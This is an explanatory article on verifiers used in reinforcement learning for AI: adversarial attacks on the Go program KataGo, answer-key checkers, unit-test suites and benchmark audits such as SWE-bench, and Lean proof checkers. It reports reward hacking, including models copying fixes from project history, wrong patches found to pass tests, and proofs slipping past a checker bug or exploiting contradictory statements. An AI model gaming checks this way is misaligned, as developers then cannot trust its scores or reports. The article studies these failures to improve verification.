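Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, still won 81% of games at 512 search steps. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. The ring attack also worked on the transformer.

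They suspect self-play because the network's design can't be the sole cause. A program may have little reason to explore unusual positions when its opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning. But the rarity of those positions can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs had practised on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones, although the differences hardly matter to a human player. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

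Redesigning the network may help it resist adversary programs. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer layers with the usual convolutional ones and cut an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

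### From the rules to an answer key

Few questions come with rules that determine whether any possible answer is correct. For mathematics questions, the usual substitute is an answer key, as in the RLVR training of *Tulu 3* and DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a learned reward model for R1-Zero because rules are harder to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, endorses that choice. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, roughly an eighth of the number of chess games AlphaZero played. It needed fewer partly because it started from a pre-trained model that could already solve some competition problems, whereas AlphaZero started with random moves.

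A higher score after such training doesn't prove that the answer key caused the gain. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model's mathematics score rose by 21.4 points after training with random rewards. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why.

According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, and developers are extending it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where they often need a judge model or a written list of criteria. But of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The error rates these studies report may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

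### Finding the answer and comparing it

A model's response to a mathematics question can run to thousands of words, so a checker has to find the final answer before comparing it with the key. Developers commonly tell the model to put that answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command, and the checker reads what is inside. If the model leaves the box empty or writes the answer in an ordinary sentence, the checker may find nothing to compare. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from *Tulu 3* that the extraction method alone can change scores on a standard mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.

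Next, the checker removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces or a different command for writing a fraction. It then tests whether the answer and the key are equal. The simplest test compares them character by character, which would reject 12/36 when the key is 1/3. A symbolic test subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. A numerical test computes both values and accepts any difference smaller than a set tolerance.

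Suppose the key for the island problem is 448/15625, or 0.028672, and an attempt ends with 0.0287. The symbolic test rejects it. A numerical test with a 1% tolerance accepts it, since the rounding error is about 0.1%. Whether the attempt deserves credit depends on whether the question asked for an exact answer, which can't be determined from the key alone.

A tolerance that is harmless for one question can be too loose for another. *Where the Verifier Fails* found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more, which can happen if a checker allows an error of one part in 10,000. Such an error hardly matters for a measured distance, but the checker would also wrongly accept 15,624 for a counting problem whose answer is 15,625.

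Settings matter as much as the choice of software. In the same audit, two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten correct answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's errors on the kinds of answer it was supposed to handle. Two developers could therefore train on the same questions with the same library and reward noticeably different attempts.

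### How often answer checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi take their main figures from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On mathematics questions, precision was at least 0.99, while average recall ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the checkers rejected roughly half of the correct answers. Science answers often include units or a descriptive phrase, which probably gives the model many more ways to write the same answer.

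Low recall makes correct examples more expensive. If a checker accepts only half of the correct attempts and no wrong ones, each correct example costs twice as much. The example that cost $2.10 with a perfect checker would cost between $2.26 and $2.44 at the recall measured for mathematics, and between $3.62 and $6.00 at the recall measured for science. An automatic checker would still be far cheaper than an expert, even if it rejected half of the correct attempts.

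In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues audited about 226,000 attempts at mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of the attempts were correct. Most of the checker's errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the share of correct answers that were rejected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes the figure correctly in its text, but a diagram gives 38% as a false negative rate. The share of correct answers among the rejections depends heavily on how good the model is. If a checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and no wrong ones, and 30% of all attempts are correct, then only about 4% of the rejected attempts are correct. With the same checker, if 86% of all attempts are correct, that share rises to about 38%. The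 audit is therefore compatible with the recall figures for mathematics. It also suggests that as a model improves, the checker's mistakes account for a growing share of the model's rejected answers.

The checker's mistakes tend to cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave a model eight attempts at each question and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's failures on the same question, where independent errors would give zero. Part of this correlation may reflect how hard the questions were. If a checker can't read the usual form of an answer, it may reject all eight attempts, and the group then provides no training signal for GRPO, however many attempts were right.

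Because the acceptances are nearly always correct, a developer can focus on the rejections. *TinyV* sends rejected attempts to a small language model for a second opinion, which adds about 6% to the time each training step takes. The *Noisy Rewards* paper sends only a random sample of rejections to such a model and uses the result to estimate how many correct answers the rules are missing. If there are 700 rejections and the second model overturns 5 in a sample of 70, the estimate is 50. But the second model can accept wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report how often theirs did. Using a second model could therefore reduce false negatives, which mostly slow training down, but add false positives, which can do more damage if the generator learns to produce them.

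### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A final-answer check does not test the model's reasoning. On the island problem, a model could make two errors that cancel out, or recall the answer from pre-training and invent the working, and still receive the same reward as for a sound derivation. Gupta and Joshi point out that this counts as a false positive if the developer wants to reward valid reasoning, but not if the developer only wants a correct answer.

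Random guesses are less likely to pass when there are more possible answers. Suppose a model solves a four-option multiple-choice question on 1% of its attempts and guesses at random on the rest. About 26% of its attempts will pass, but only about 4% of those passes will come from real solutions. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the model solved an AIME problem at the same 1% rate and otherwise guessed at random from that range, about 91% of its passes would come from real solutions. Competition problems with numerical answers are useful for training partly because guesses so rarely pass.

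A chess player can win with a bad move if the opponent fails to punish it. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so a bad habit that won games early in training will often lose them later. An answer key doesn't change, so training will keep rewarding flawed reasoning if it reliably reaches the right number on the training questions.

Checking each reasoning step would address this, but it takes much more work and introduces its own errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate from *DeepSeekMath* that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large dataset of human judgments on individual steps in mathematical solutions.

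### The work behind an answer key

A stored answer covers only one question, unlike the rules of chess, which cover every possible game. R1-Zero's training could use up to 332,800 questions, counting repeats, and each needed a reference answer or some other check before the first attempt. Unless a program generates the questions along with their answers, someone has to solve each one or collect an existing solution.

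The people who write reference answers and checkers also make mistakes. Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried to build a set of wrong reference answers by collecting answers that a checker had marked as wrong. They found that 16.4% of these were actually right, because the official answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They also found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that required turning a question into a database query.

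An answer key limits training to questions that somebody has already answered. No key is needed when an answer can be tested against the question itself, as in Sudoku. Some researchers also do without a key by treating the model's most common answer as correct, but this reinforces the error whenever that answer is wrong. AlphaZero needed no answer key, so it could keep learning from games that no human player would have known how to judge.

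## Unit tests for programs

A verifier for code runs the program rather than comparing its text with an answer key, because two correct programs for the same task can look completely different. Programmers already check their own work this way with unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call one part of a program with a chosen input and compare the output with the expected result. In RLVR for code, an attempt usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test in the task's test suite and 0 if it fails any. Someone still has to know the right output for each test, as with an answer key, and the suite covers only a few of the possible inputs, so a program that passes may still fail on others.

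### A wrong function that passes

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years. The suite has three tests: 2024 should give true, 2023 false and 2000 true. A model writes:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

This function returns true for every year divisible by 4, so it passes all three tests and earns the full reward. But a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 1900 and 2100. It makes three such errors in every 400 years, or 0.75% of years. The choice of inputs can matter more than the number of tests, because a single test of 1900 would catch the error, while a hundred tests on randomly chosen years would miss it 47% of the time.

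A test suite cannot cover every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit integers, for example, has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. Passing the tests shows that the program is correct on the inputs tested, but its correctness on other inputs is an inference. A formal proof can cover all inputs, but few programs have one.

### From a bug report to a training task

For larger tasks, developers can reuse the tests of open-source projects, whose code and history are public. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, draws on 12 Python projects, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Each task comes from an issue (a written bug report or request) and the code change that resolved it. The project's tests that fail on the old code and pass after the change show whether an attempt fixes the problem. Regression tests,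 which pass both before and after the change, show whether the attempt breaks something else.

To train a model on such a task, a developer's software starts a container, an isolated copy of the project as it was just before the fix, with all the software it needs. The model gets the issue and the old code but not the tests. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code. When it stops, the developer's software runs both groups of tests and returns 1 if they all pass. The next attempt starts in a fresh container, so the setup meets Karpathy's condition that a practice environment be resettable.

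The container must also prevent the model from finding the real fix. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks of the same kind. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes two precautions: removing the project's history from the container while the model works, and blocking access to GitHub, which hosts the projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped the benchmark in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied the solution from the project's history.

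### How many wrong programs get through

Incorrect programs can pass small test suites. HumanEval, once a standard benchmark, is a set of 164 short programming problems. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus expanded its tests 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered models' pass rates by up to 28.9%, and that 11% of the benchmark's own reference solutions were wrong.

MBPP, a similar collection that researchers still use for training, has about three tests per task. EvalPlus adds about 105 more to each. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) had a small model write solutions and found that the extra tests rejected 15.30% of the solutions that had passed the original tests.

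Tests from real projects have gaps too. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a curated part of SWE-bench, that searched for patches known to be wrong that would still pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% on the first try. Ordinary attempts would produce such patches less often, because the attack searched for them deliberately.

### Two audits by OpenAI

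OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500, or about ten expert reviews for each problem kept. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), mostly in tests that rejected correct work.

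In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the issue. For example, one suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the issue. One of these came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the model had a description of only one.

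The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems and chose ones that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark, but the other 362 problems were not audited. Choosing problems this way also makes an audit poor at finding lenient tests, since models tend to pass problems with such tests.

A test that requires a detail missing from the task description can reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included a recollection that the project had added this parameter at about that time. Training on such a task would reinforce recall of the project's later history.

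OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional engineer had reviewed every problem before release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true number could be higher.

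Some of these faults made tests reject correct solutions, and others let incorrect ones pass. In one task that The Decoder describes, the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two. The engineers judged that tests that checked too little were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right about all 249 tasks, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could explain up to about 69 of those passes. In the rest, the model met requirements that the instructions had left out or misstated, either by guessing well or from memory.

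A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an audit that relied on Anthropic's model Claude to check 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task required a way to register with an invitation and no email address, yet both of its tests supplied an email address. A random sample is better for finding lenient tests than a set of tasks that models often fail, though a model's judgments need checking too.

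Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so other developers cannot remove the broken ones. Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, announced a revised benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, on 22 September 2026. Scale Labs described it as a "cleaner, harder-to-game" version but accepted that benchmarks built from GitHub issues have real limitations.

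### Tests written by a model

Many programming problems come without tests, so developers often have a model write them. To write a test, the model has to predict the correct output, which it can get wrong. If each test independently has a 10% chance of expecting the wrong output, a correct program passes one test 90% of the time but passes all four tests in a suite only 66% of the time. On a harder problem, where that chance is 30%, it passes all four 24% of the time. Adding tests therefore removes correct programs as well as wrong ones, and it removes more of the correct ones when the problems are harder.

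In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote new tests to repair weak test suites, but 61.9% of the time the new tests were defective and rejected the project's own fix.

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) measured how such tests affect the model trained on the results. A stronger model wrote problems, solutions and tests. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 solutions that met a given standard, mixed with 70,000 existing competition-style examples. They varied the standard and compared the average share of benchmark problems the model solved on the first try.

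| Change in the training data | Effect on the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Solutions must pass two tests instead of one | +3 |
| Solutions must pass three or four tests instead of two | Negative |
| Tests target edge cases instead of following from the problem description alone | +3 |
| Each test must also fail at least one candidate solution | +1 more |
| Three models write the tests instead of one | C++ +3, Java +1, JavaScript −0.1, Python −1 |
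| 40% of problems are hard instead of 20% | +6 |
| Solutions mostly pass their tests instead of mostly failing, on the same problems | +3 |

Requiring solutions to pass more tests hurt performance because it disproportionately removed the harder problems, as expected from the arithmetic above. Lowering the required pass rate brought some of them back, and models trained on solutions that passed at least 60 to 80% of their tests generally did better than models trained only on solutions that passed every test. But this depended on good tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the required pass rate to 70% raised the score by a point with the edge-case tests and reduced it by half a point with the basic ones.

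Gureja and colleagues also had programmers review the basic tests in 300 samples. Only 21% of the tests were correct and complete, and another 53.6% were correct but missed cases. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. The model's tests therefore let bugs through and also rejected good programs.

In these experiments, the difficulty of the problems mattered more than the correctness of the solutions. This may not hold for reinforcement learning, which the researchers did not try. Their model imitated a stronger model's solutions, so a wrong solution was one bad example among many. In reinforcement learning, a model can repeat the same bug, and a test suite that misses the bug will reward it every time.

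### An experiment with a leaky suite

Zhang tested this directly by using GRPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on the same 250 tasks with each set of MBPP tests. In the "leaky" version, an attempt earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the "hardened" version, it had to pass the roughly 105 extra tests instead. Both versions used 400 training steps and groups of eight attempts, and Zhang repeated each with five random seeds. He preregistered the main comparison, fixing the outcome and the threshold for judging it before he had any results.

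The leaky version earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On 292 tasks that neither version had trained on, it scored 0.20 points lower than the other version when graded with the extra tests. The 90% confidence interval for that gap runs from −0.42 to 0.74 points, within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss. Both versions improved on the original model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. The higher reward didn't reflect any extra skill, so a developer who judged progress by training reward would have been misled.

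Most of the wrongly rewarded attempts came from a minority of tasks that Zhang had identified before training. He drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This flagged 77 of the 250 tasks as leaky. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on those tasks failed the extra tests, against 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all the wrongly rewarded attempts came from 18 tasks, so a developer could remove much of the problem by repairing a few test suites.

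Failing an extra test didn't always mean that a program was wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 recorded failures among rewarded attempts and confirmed a real bug in 1,342, or 47.57%. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected, programs tested on inputs that the task ruled out, and programs that ran out of time or memory. Under his first set of rules, the share of real bugs was 68.84%, but it fell as he found more faults in the extra tests. The 95% interval is still wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the failures cluster in a few tasks.

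Rewarding bugs did little damage, and Zhang's evidence suggests this was because the leaky suite rewarded mistakes the model was already making and didn't teach it new ones. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the tasks where wrong programs earned the most reward. The share of rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training, and a search found no sign of code written to trick the tests. GRPO gave correct programs and programs with undetected bugs the same advantage when they were in the same group, so it did not favour the bugs. But in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive, so the update favoured only programs that failed the extra tests.

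Zhang's result is compatible with the three-point gain from correct solutions that Gureja and colleagues found. They compared solutions that passed 85% of their tests on average with solutions that passed 5%. The training material in Zhang's two versions was much more similar, because only about 7% of the rewarded programs in the leaky version had confirmed bugs.

Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, gave similar results for where the reward leaked and how much of it went to real bugs. Doubling the training steps produced no detectable growth in the problem, although the test on Meta's model would probably have missed a rise of four points. On held-out tasks with leaky suites, the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse after leaky training, but the DeepSeek model did better. These results all come from small models writing short functions. A larger model with a longer task and control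 over its environment has more ways to find and exploit a gap.

### What an environment costs

Checking tasks and their environments adds to the expense of better tests. The work behind SWE-bench Verified suggests why Barber and Denain's interviewees put such high prices on complex software tasks. The benchmark's 1,699 candidate problems took 5,097 expert reviews, and the later audit of 138 problems took at least 828 more. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes an automated way to collect such tasks, acknowledges that reliable environments often need substantial manual checking, which limits how many a developer can build. Even a finished environment may not run properly elsewhere. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of the 500 problems that Epoch validated on its own infrastructure.

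Running the environments also takes a lot of storage and computing. The 731 containers that the Center for AI Safety built for SWE-Bench Pro took up 2.3 terabytes, or about 3 gigabytes each. Each task ran on 8 processors with 16 gigabytes of memory and a 100-minute limit. At those settings, 64 attempts at one task could use up to 853 processor-hours, on top of the computing for the model itself, while checking 64 answers to the island problem would take a fraction of a second.

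### What the tests leave out

A program can pass nearly all of its tests and still not work as a whole. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), models built 17 web applications through 241 successive requests, and an AI agent then used each finished product in a browser, following 544 test plans in total. The strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Products had an average of 32 plans each, so if failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of plans would produce a fully working product only 52% of the time. A reward for the fraction of tests passed would give such a model a nearly perfect score.

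Other qualities don't show up in a program's output. Gureja and colleagues note that their scores don't measure readability, maintainability or efficiency. Scale Labs plans a separate *SWE Atlas* leaderboard for refactoring, which means reorganising code to make it easier to read and change while keeping its behaviour the same. A test of behaviour gives the original and refactored versions equal scores. If a developer rewards only passing tests, the reward doesn't discourage working code that is hard to change safely.

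Security flaws often affect a program's behaviour only on inputs that an ordinary user would never enter. A function that finds a customer by pasting the typed name into a database command works for ordinary names, but someone who types a fragment of database code instead might be able to read every customer's record. A programmer can add a test for that input, but only after thinking of the attack.

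## Formal proof checkers

Unlike unit tests, a mathematical proof can cover every input, but an ordinary proof needs an expert to check it. When an OpenAI model wrote proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, three former winners graded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A few weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that such grading could support training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." A formal proof checker is a program that does the expert's checking, but it works only on proofs written in a language precise enough for a computer to process.

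Much recent AI work uses Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In many programming languages every value has a type, such as a number or a piece of text, and the compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term, or expression, of that type. Here is a complete theorem:

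```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions `p` and `q`, if `h` is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" holds. The second line is the proof. `h.right` is the part of `h` that proves `q`, `h.left` is the part that proves `p`, and `And.intro` joins them in the new order. Lean's kernel, a small program, works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. If `h.left` came first, the kernel would reject the proof, because a proof of `p` would be where the statement requires a proof of `q`.

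People usually build long terms with tactics, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* as small programs that advance a proof one logical step at a time. Lean assembles the results into a single term, and the kernel checks all of it. A tactic may have bugs and a language model may write nonsense, but the kernel should reject any invalid term that results. A bug in the kernel could let an invalid proof through, but the kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely.

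### What a developer still has to trust

A model can bypass a correct kernel if other parts of the system allow it. Lean accepts axioms without proof. Mathlib uses a few standard ones, but if a task's file adds another, a model may be able to "prove" the target by citing it. The `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code and accepts the result, so the developer has to trust the whole compiler. Compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`, from which any statement follows.

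*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug outside Lean's kernel that affected published results. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a useful theorem. Before Lean 4.20.0, it could leave a gap in a proof, and a second error could then make Lean stop, without warning, before sending the theorem to the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug and never reached the kernel.

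Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey's claim that RLVR is almost immune to reward hacking because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. The `apply?` bug is a counterexample if "proof checker" means all the software that returns the score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions of Lean and printing the axioms behind each proof. Lean's community has also released comparator, a tool that allows only a conservative set of axioms and bans the riskier tactics.

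### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, applied AlphaZero's method to Lean. The current list of hypotheses and goals serves as the board position, and a tactic serves as a move. Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new position, and the game ends when no goals remain or time runs out. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 10 more tactics, AlphaProof counts only the longer branch, so the score from that point is −10 instead of −13.

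Hubert and colleagues trained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 examples of the tactics people had used in Mathlib proofs. Given a position, the network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search follows the most promising lines. A tactic can be any of endless lines of text, unlike a chess move, which comes from a short list of legal ones. The search therefore samples from the network's suggestions and draws more of them at important points. Unlike a chess player, who needs only one good move, the search also has to prove every part of a goal that splits.

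AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove, because mathematics has no single starting position as chess does, and people had written far too few statements in Lean. DeepMind fine-tuned a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task called automatic formalization. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

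Many of these translations were presumably wrong, but a mistranslated statement is still a definite mathematical claim that AlphaProof could practise on. Since a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a statement is false, the training program randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement. The network then learned from both successful proofs and successful disproofs.

This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. One chip would need about 219 years to do the same work, compared with about five years for AlphaZero's chess games, which ran on much older chips. The training also reduced the amount of search needed later. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past IMO problems with 300 search steps per problem, a rate that earlier versions didn't reach even with far more steps.

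Extending AlphaProof's search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one chip raised the share of problems it solved by more than 10 percentage points, both on past IMO problems and on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. For problems it still could not solve, a generator wrote variants of each one, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on those with the same reinforcement learning method. It could solve some of the variants, so it had successes to learn from. This training added another 15 points on each set of problems. Many of the new solutions came within the first 50 TPU-days per problem, which is a hundred times the compute of the 12-hour search.

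At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the combined result, four of six problems, as the first AI performance at silver-medal level. AlphaProof's solutions took days of computing, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

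Later systems have overtaken it. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, and both AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. Contest scores can't rank two systems that both get full marks, and developers have moved on to research problems. Aristotle and AxiomProver have each formalized solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

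### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel verifies only that a proof establishes its formal statement, which may not match the intended question. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof's outputs as completely free of "hallucinations" because the kernel has verified them, but this is right only about the steps of a proof.

An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, contained a clear example. The original problem, from the 2011 IMO shortlist, concerns an endless word made of the letters a and b that repeats every $N$ letters. $N$ is the minimal period, so the word doesn't repeat at any shorter interval. The translation expressed this condition as:

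```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

In English, for every number $N'$ below $N$, including zero, the word $W$ does not repeat every $N'$ letters. But every word "repeats" after a shift of zero letters, because $W(z+0)=W(z)$ at every position $z$. The problem requires $N$ to be greater than zero, so the condition applies to $N'=0$ and requires $W$ to differ from itself.

No word can meet that condition, so the theorem's assumptions are contradictory and any conclusion follows from them. A model proved the theorem in a few lines by deriving the contradiction, without doing any of the combinatorics. The kernel correctly accepted this proof, because the theorem as translated is vacuously true. The correct translation would require $N'$ to be greater than zero. If a developer trained a model on the faulty version, the model would get the same reward for finding the error as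 for solving an Olympiad problem.

Other mistranslations make a correct answer impossible to prove. Lean's functions have to return a value for every input, so subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. One of the audit's examples asks when $t^2-12t+180$ equals 160, for $t$ between 1 and 6. The answer is $t=2$, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the translation treats $t$ as a natural number, so Lean evaluates 4 − 24 as 0 and the formula gives 180 instead of 160.

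### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such faults and ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems. The programs returned 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, for instance about a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. The programs mechanically certified a fault in 398 of the findings, by finding a counterexample, deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses or detecting an improper axiom. About half of these were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

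These totals don't give an error rate. The benchmark miniF2F appears in seven versions, so the same fault can count several times, and some warnings are false alarms. When the researchers examined 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 were real. The programs also can't detect a statement that is sound mathematics but differs from the original problem, so the true number of faults could be higher or lower than the totals.

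Faulty problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers chose 20 problems with certified faults, all impossible to prove as written, and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the faulty versions, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. Pass rates fell after repairs to ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook problems, because some of its statements had been weaker than the originals and therefore easier to prove.

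Finding errors of meaning takes more judgment. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to check 92 labeled problems for six kinds of error. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its reports were correct. It did worst on translations that misstate the logic of a problem. A model can therefore narrow down what a person has to read, but someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to do the final check.

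A prover can also help find mistranslated statements, because a surprisingly easy proof is a warning sign. Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses this method deliberately, with instructions suggesting that an AI auditor test definitions on special cases and try to prove or disprove special cases of the theorems.

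### Replacing an answer key with a Lean check

According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, AlphaProof's translator succeeded on the first try 60% of the time. The failures matter little when a system needs only a large supply of problems, but they matter much more when the developer wants to check the answer to a particular question.

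Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, tested whether Lean could do that job in training. They used 7,500 competition-style mathematics problems but withheld the answers. The generator made eight attempts at each problem, and the program took the most common final answer as a candidate. A translator then turned the question and candidate answer into a Lean statement, and a prover tried to prove it. If the prover succeeded, the attempts with that answer received a reward of 1 and the others 0. Each group of eight attempts needed only one Lean check, which reduced the computation required.

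If the prover failed, the answer might be wrong, or the translation or proof search might have failed. The method then mostly sets the candidate aside and ranks the remaining answers by how common they are. Suppose five attempts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20, and Lean can't confirm 12. With the experiment's settings, the rewards are about −0.002 for each 12, +0.108 for each 15 and −0.204 for the 20. These sum to zero, but the model can still learn from them. The risk is that 12 was correct and training now favours 15.

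The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming, following instructions and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Trained on true answers | Trained with the Lean check | Trained on the majority answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 35.56 | 35.40 | 32.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 31.53 | 31.85 | 30.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 43.90 | 43.90 | 41.42 |

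The Lean check nearly matched the true answers on average, but results varied by test. For Qwen2.5-7B, true answers gave better results on the AIME competition in both 2024 (18.33% against 13.75%) and 2025 (11.25% against 7.50%). The Lean version offset this with better results elsewhere, especially on a test of general knowledge (50.00% against 45.09%). It also did better when Chen and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solved if any of several attempts was right, which suggests that its answers were more varied.

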